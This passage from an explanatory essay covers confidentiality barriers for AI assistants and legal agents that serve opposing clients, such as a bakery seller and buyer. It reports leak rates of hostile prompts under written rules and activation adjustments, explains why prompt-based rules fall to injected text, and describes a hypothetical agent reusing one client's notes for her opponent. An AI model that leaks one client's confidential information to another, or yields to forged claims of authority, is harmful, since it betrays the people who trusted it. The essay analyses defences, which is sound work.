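| No limits | 96.8% | 97.0% | Not tested |
| Written rules in the prompt | 9.0% | 42.2% | 14.0% |
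| Adjusted activations | 0.0% | 2.5% | 1.0% |

The adjustment added about 0.01 to 0.14 seconds to each reply compared with written rules. It hardly changed the quality of Llama's permitted answers and made Qwen's much better, so the models weren't withholding confidential information simply by refusing to answer.

A related method, described by Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) in *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models*, did less well under attack. It pushed the activations toward the average pattern for the user's department and away from the patterns for other departments. Hostile prompts still got through 8% to 10% of the time, compared with 28% to 31% for written rules, and replies took 10% to 25% longer than without any rules. Several of the same researchers worked on both methods, so an independent test would be useful.

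Even a 1% leak rate is too high against an opponent who can keep trying. If each of Ben's attempts had an independent 1% chance of working, 20 attempts would give him an 18% chance of learning Ana's minimum. At the 14% rate for written rules, his chance would be 95%. Sun and colleagues don't claim a formal guarantee, and they recommend using their method alongside ordinary access controls.

### Instructions and code

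A written rule such as "never reveal one client's information to another" is only more text for the model to read. Bhattarai and Vu of Los Alamos National Laboratory argue that neither such rules nor training can guarantee that the model will comply. The model receives its operator's instructions, the user's messages and any documents in a single stream. It can't reliably verify where a sentence came from, so an attacker can always try to write one that looks official.

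They compare this with an old weakness in databases, where someone could type a command into a form and the database would run it. Programmers fixed this by sending commands and data separately, rather than by trying to make the database detect suspicious text.

The theorem shows only that some text has a probability above zero of fooling a model that relies on content alone, so attacks may still be rare and difficult. Ana would still prefer a locked file to a model that has been asked to keep the file confidential, especially since locking it is easy.

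In the proposed system, the model picks an action from a fixed list, such as "read file" or "send message," and fills in the details, but it never carries out the action itself. A separate program that isn't a language model checks the user's identity and the labels on the information, then allows or denies the action. Ben could persuade his assistant that he owns the bakery and should see its accounts. The assistant would ask for Ana's file, but the program would deny the request because Ben's claims don't affect its checks.

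Li and colleagues try to get closer to this by training models to write out, before answering, which permissions a question requires, which the user has, and whether they match. They report that unauthorized requests almost never succeeded. On the same two knowledge tests, results ranged from a gain of 1.5 percentage points to a loss of 10.3 compared with ordinary training, so this method doesn't clearly preserve performance better than separate adapters do. They also found that written rules tend to confuse models when a user has valid permission for something else. Ben is such a user, since he is a customer with a real account but no right to Ana's file. Their method probably makes the model better at spotting this, but the model still makes the decision, so Bhattarai and Vu's objection applies here too.

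Rules enforced in code can't prevent every leak. If Ana authorizes her agent to email Ben, the program will let it send "she'd rather not go below four hundred," because emailing Ben is a permitted action. The operator could label Ana's minimum as off-limits in messages to Ben, but the agent needs the figure to decide what to offer, so its offers will still reflect it.

### An agent that changes sides

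These measures apply together in a law firm. Suppose Dana used an AI agent on the bakery sale and brings the agent, along with its notes, to her new firm. The firm properly screens Dana from Ben's lawsuit over the broken oven, but nobody thinks to screen the agent, and Iris uses it in her work for Ben.

During the sale, the agent read Ana's emails and saved a note that the oven had failed twice in January. Iris now asks it to draft questions for Ana. It searches its notes for "oven," finds that one, and suggests asking for all repair records from January. Iris thinks this is a sensible guess. Ana's confidential information has already helped Ben, even though Iris has never seen the note and Dana has told her nothing.

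Pereyra (2026) wrote *Agents and Ethical Walls* for Harvey, a company that sells AI to law firms. He writes that under current ethics rules, an agent's knowledge from one matter "unambiguously" contaminates its work on an opposing one. He argues that a human who came across a restricted document might notice and stop, but an agent would just use it.

The Brewer-Nash read rule gives the right result here. Because the agent has read Ana's dataset, it can't open Ben's, so the firm has to give Ben's case to someone else. This is easy with software, because Iris can start a new agent on the same model, with empty notes and permission to open only Ben's files. Nobody can make a copy of Dana who has never met Ana, so the law has to rely heavily on Dana's promise of confidentiality.

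The new agent is clean only if the firm doesn't give it the old notes or any search index or summary made from them. The firm could keep general lessons, such as how to format a request for documents, if a lawyer on Ana's side of the barrier first removed anything traceable to her. Iris can't do that job without reading the note about January.

Harvey claims that its product enforces barriers when an agent searches for documents, when it stores information between tasks and when it writes. According to Pereyra, each client matter should have a hard boundary, and the product should copy existing barriers from the firm's document and conflict-checking systems so nobody has to set them up twice. He also recommends logging every document an agent opens. A complete log would let the firm show Ana which files Ben's agent had opened, which is better evidence than Dana's sworn word. The article gives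 no test results, so a firm would have to ask for them.

### How to find the conflict in the first place

All of this depends on someone knowing that Ana and Ben are opponents. *Caching and Auditing in the RPPM Model* (2014), a paper on access control, assumes that the conflict classes are set when the system starts up and never change. A law firm comes fairly close to this by asking for the names of everyone involved before it takes a case. In a consumer app, what Ana is doing usually becomes clear in her third message, after she has already mentioned her minimum.

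The operator could compare Ana's and Ben's conversations less intrusively by extracting only the bakery's address from each and comparing scrambled versions. Scrambling wouldn't hide much, because anyone with access to the scrambled addresses could scramble the address of every bakery in town and see which ones matched.

A million users also make about 500 billion pairs to compare. If the software wrongly matched only one pair in a billion, it would still report about 500 conflicts that didn't exist.

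And once the operator finds a real conflict, it can't do much about it without revealing something about another client. If the app tells Ben that it can't advise him because of a conflict of interest, he learns that someone else in the sale uses it. If he already knows that Ana has her own lawyer, he can guess that there is a rival bidder. Ben could even look for conflicts on purpose by opening new accounts and claiming to be interested in one business after another. He could infer from each refusal that somebody was probably buying or selling that business.

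The Brewer-Nash rules explain why this is hard to avoid. A program that compares Ana's and Ben's conversations has read both datasets, so the write rule forbids it to write to either client. That includes sending a refusal, which would be based on the other client's confidential information.

The app could hide refusals caused by real conflicts among random ones. Suppose that 1% of people who ask about a business sale have an opponent on the app. If the app refused all of them and a random 1% of everyone else, only about half of the refusals would reflect a real conflict. But a refusal would still raise a user's estimate of a conflict from 1% to about 50%, and the app would be turning away people who had no conflict. It would also have to give the same answer every time someone asked about the same business, or a user could ask repeatedly to find out whether a refusal was random.

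A law firm that declines a case may also reveal that it represents the other side, but firms turn down work for many reasons, and most people don't call 50 firms to see which ones decline.

It seems better for a mass-market service to assume that any user's opponent may also be a user than to look for individual conflicts. It can give everyone the full barrier from the start and, when someone describes a deal, warn them that the other side may also be using the service. Ana would then get the same protection whether or not Ben had an account, but she would lose the chance to object to the service advising him. A service for law firms is different because the firms already have client lists and a duty to check them for conflicts, and software can apply the results.

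### What no barrier divides

Ana and Ben still share the same base weights even if their sessions, caches, files and adapters are separate. Jayaraman and colleagues' definition of a correct system expressly allows every answer to draw on those weights. Checking that every file is properly locked would not reveal whether the weights favor early compromise. Giving each side a different base model would remove this shared tendency, but one model would probably negotiate better than the other.

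The barriers also don't separate either client from the company that runs the system. If that company earns $8,000 when Ben takes out a loan, it could still steer Ana toward him. Brewer and Nash wrote their rules for a bank's analysts, so the rules don't restrict whoever owns the computer.

The provider can also change the model at any time. Adjustments to activations depend on patterns in one particular set of weights, so the provider would have to derive and test them again for a new model. Even the guarantee that Bhattarai and Vu offer depends on the permission program being correct, and the provider or the operator usually writes that program. An outside inspector could confirm that it works today, but would have to check it again after every significant update. If the provider retrained the model halfway through the bakery sale and made it quicker to settle, Ana's advice would change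 overnight, and the access logs would not reveal the change because nobody had opened her file.
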